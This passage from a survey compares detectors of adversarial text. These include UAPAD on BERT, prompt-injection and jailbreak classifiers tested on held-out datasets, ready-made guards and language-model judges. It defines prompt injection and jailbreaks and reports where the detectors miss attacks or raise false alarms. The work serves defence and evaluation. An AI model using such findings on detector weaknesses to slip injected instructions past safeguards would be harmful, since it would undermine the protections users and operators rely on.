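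Gao and colleagues tested UAPAD on BERT, a language model they trained separately for three tasks. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full reviews, and AGNews contains news articles sorted by topic. The table shows detection accuracy averaged over three word-replacement attacks. The easier test includes only successful attacks, while the harder one also includes failed attempts.

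| Dataset | UAPAD, easier test | Best other detector, easier test | UAPAD, harder test | Best other detector, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| IMDB | 83.0% | 83.0% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| AGNews | 95.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% | 84.9% |

The 79.6% on IMDB is doubtful, because that detector's published results there repeat its SST-2 results almost exactly. The next best detector averaged 74.3%.

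UAPAD would still raise many false alarms. Its accuracy and F1 scores on the harder SST-2 test imply a false positive rate of roughly 16–20%, assuming half the texts were adversarial. UAPAD gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has no threshold to adjust. Developers could change the factor of 0.5, but they would need clean texts from the new domain to choose a value that meets a target false positive rate.

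UAPAD adds little delay. Ordinary classification of 1,500 texts took 3.42 seconds on SST-2 and 4.33 on IMDB, while UAPAD took 3.58 and 4.61 seconds, about 5–6% longer. RDE, which estimates how densely clean texts occupy the region around an input, took 76.8 and 102.3 seconds. UAPAD is fast because a GPU can process both versions of a text together, but it still does about twice the computation of ordinary classification, so a service with fully occupied GPUs might need almost twice as many.

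UAPAD still needs refitting because developers have to compute a new δ for each trained classifier. However, the information about the dataset now comes from the classifier's weights instead of its training data.

UAPAD's tests cover only word replacements, but attackers can also change characters or rewrite whole sentences. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to handle all three in classifiers of hate speech, rumours and extremist content. A language model rewords each text several times without changing its meaning, and the system classifies all the versions and combines the results. This makes the attacker's exact wording matter less, but it does not flag attacks. The method could work on new kinds of attack, but generating and classifying several texts per input adds much more computation at runtime than UAPAD does. The classifiers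 are also trained on adversarial texts, which adds work at design time.

### Prompt classifiers on unseen datasets

Prompt classifiers protect language models from malicious instructions. A prompt injection puts one in material the model processes, such as an email or web page. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model ignore its safety rules. Developers often train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on a random split, so the training and test data contain prompts from the same datasets.

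Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with holding out whole datasets. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for the test. The classifier is a logistic regression that reads a language model's internal outputs at the end of the prompt. Fomin trained a version for each of the 17 remaining datasets, using the other 16 as training data. The table gives ROC-AUCs for classifiers built on four language models:

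| Language model | Random split | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the increase may come from score shifts between versions of the classifier. The held-out ROC-AUCs combine scores from 17 versions, so they fall if one version scores every prompt higher, even if it separates its own test prompts well. Recalibration could correct that part of the increase.

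Results for individual datasets, again with Llama, show how uneven the loss is:

| Dataset | Share of malicious prompts | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

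Mosscap contains only malicious prompts, so accuracy on it is a detection rate, which fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Enron contains only ordinary emails, and the false positive rate on it rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

The false positive rate also varied widely among held-out datasets. At the same threshold, it was only 0.4% on Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions. Testing on Dolly would therefore give a company that screens emails a badly misleading estimate of its false positive rate. Detection rates ranged from 43% to 99% on the datasets with only malicious prompts. They also depended on the language model. On one dataset, the classifier detected 98.9% of the prompts with Llama and none with the smaller Qwen model.

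Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the overall false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but lowered the detection rate for jailbreaks from 71.2% to 59.5%. The best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. Similarly, Tehabsim and colleagues found that their jailbreak detector raised far more false alarms on real users' prompts than on the curated prompts used to set its threshold.

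### Why the accuracy falls

One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing the source is enough to get the label right. If the training data include Enron, for example, the classifier can learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset from Llama's internal outputs, and it was right 89% of the time. Single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

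Fomin also looked for individual features that depend on particular datasets. These come from a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that SAEgis uses to detect adversarial images. The measure for feature j is

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on all datasets and w_j(−i) is its weight without dataset i. If leaving out one dataset reduces a weight from 2 to 0.1, r_j is at most 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had an r_j below 0.5. Removing them changed the ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the fall in accuracy.

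Seven standard ways of improving performance across domains also failed to solve the problem. They changed overall held-out accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Sparse features alone were also unreliable. They gave a lower ROC-AUC than ordinary internal outputs with Llama (0.838 compared with 0.912), but higher accuracy with Gemma (76.2% compared with 68.3%).

### Ready-made classifiers and language models as judges

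Developers can avoid training a detector by using a ready-made prompt classifier. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's classifier flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but detected only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in outside material. Deepset's classifier detected 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones.

A general language model can also judge prompts without further training, but its results depend heavily on its instructions. Across four wordings of the instructions, the detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% at a false positive rate of 1.4% to 93% at 18.9%. The most sensitive wording flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Each wording gives only one combination of detection rate and false positive rate, so developers cannot adjust the trade-off as finely as they could with a threshold.

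The balance of harmless and malicious prompts in a held-out test set limits how precisely it can measure false positive and detection rates. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), about 97% of the 3,296 prompts from unseen datasets are jailbreaks. Only about 100 are harmless, so each false alarm adds about one percentage point to the false positive rate. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) uses 10,327 harmless and 376 malicious prompts, enough to measure a 1% false positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but an 80% detection rate only to within about 4 points. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes harmless prompts that resemble injections, which makes its test of false alarms more demanding.

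### Where the comparison with images breaks down

An adversarial image is a slightly altered version of a clean image, and both have the same correct label. The texts that UAPAD detects are similar, because the attacker tries to preserve the original meaning. A malicious prompt, however, is malicious because of its meaning and context, and it doesn't need a harmless original. "Forward this report to the finance team" is an ordinary request when a user types it, but a prompt injection when an attacker puts it in a web page that the model is summarising.

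Some tests for image detectors therefore have no direct equivalent for prompts. Researchers cannot fix the perturbation budget across datasets or compare attacks with random noise of equal size. Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification also does not carry over directly, because it depends on the distance between an original input and its altered version.

The definition of an attack can also change between prompt datasets. AdvBench contains harmful requests, whereas *LlamaFirewall* (2025) evaluates its detector, PromptGuard, on jailbreak techniques regardless of whether the content is harmful. In Fomin's tests, LlamaGuard, a harmful-content classifier, detected 97% of harmful requests but 29% of jailbreaks. PromptGuard 2 detected 37% of harmful requests and 49% of jailbreaks. A prompt classifier may lose accuracy on a new dataset because "malicious" is defined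 differently there. Image detectors can avoid this problem between CIFAR-10 and SVHN because researchers can define adversarial examples on both with the same attack and perturbation budget.

System robust accuracy counts a missed adversarial image as a success if the classifier still labels it correctly. The equivalent for a prompt would be a language model refusing a malicious instruction that the detector missed. Fomin counts every prompt labelled malicious as an attack, whether or not the model would have followed it, so the detection rates don't measure how many missed prompts would have caused harm.
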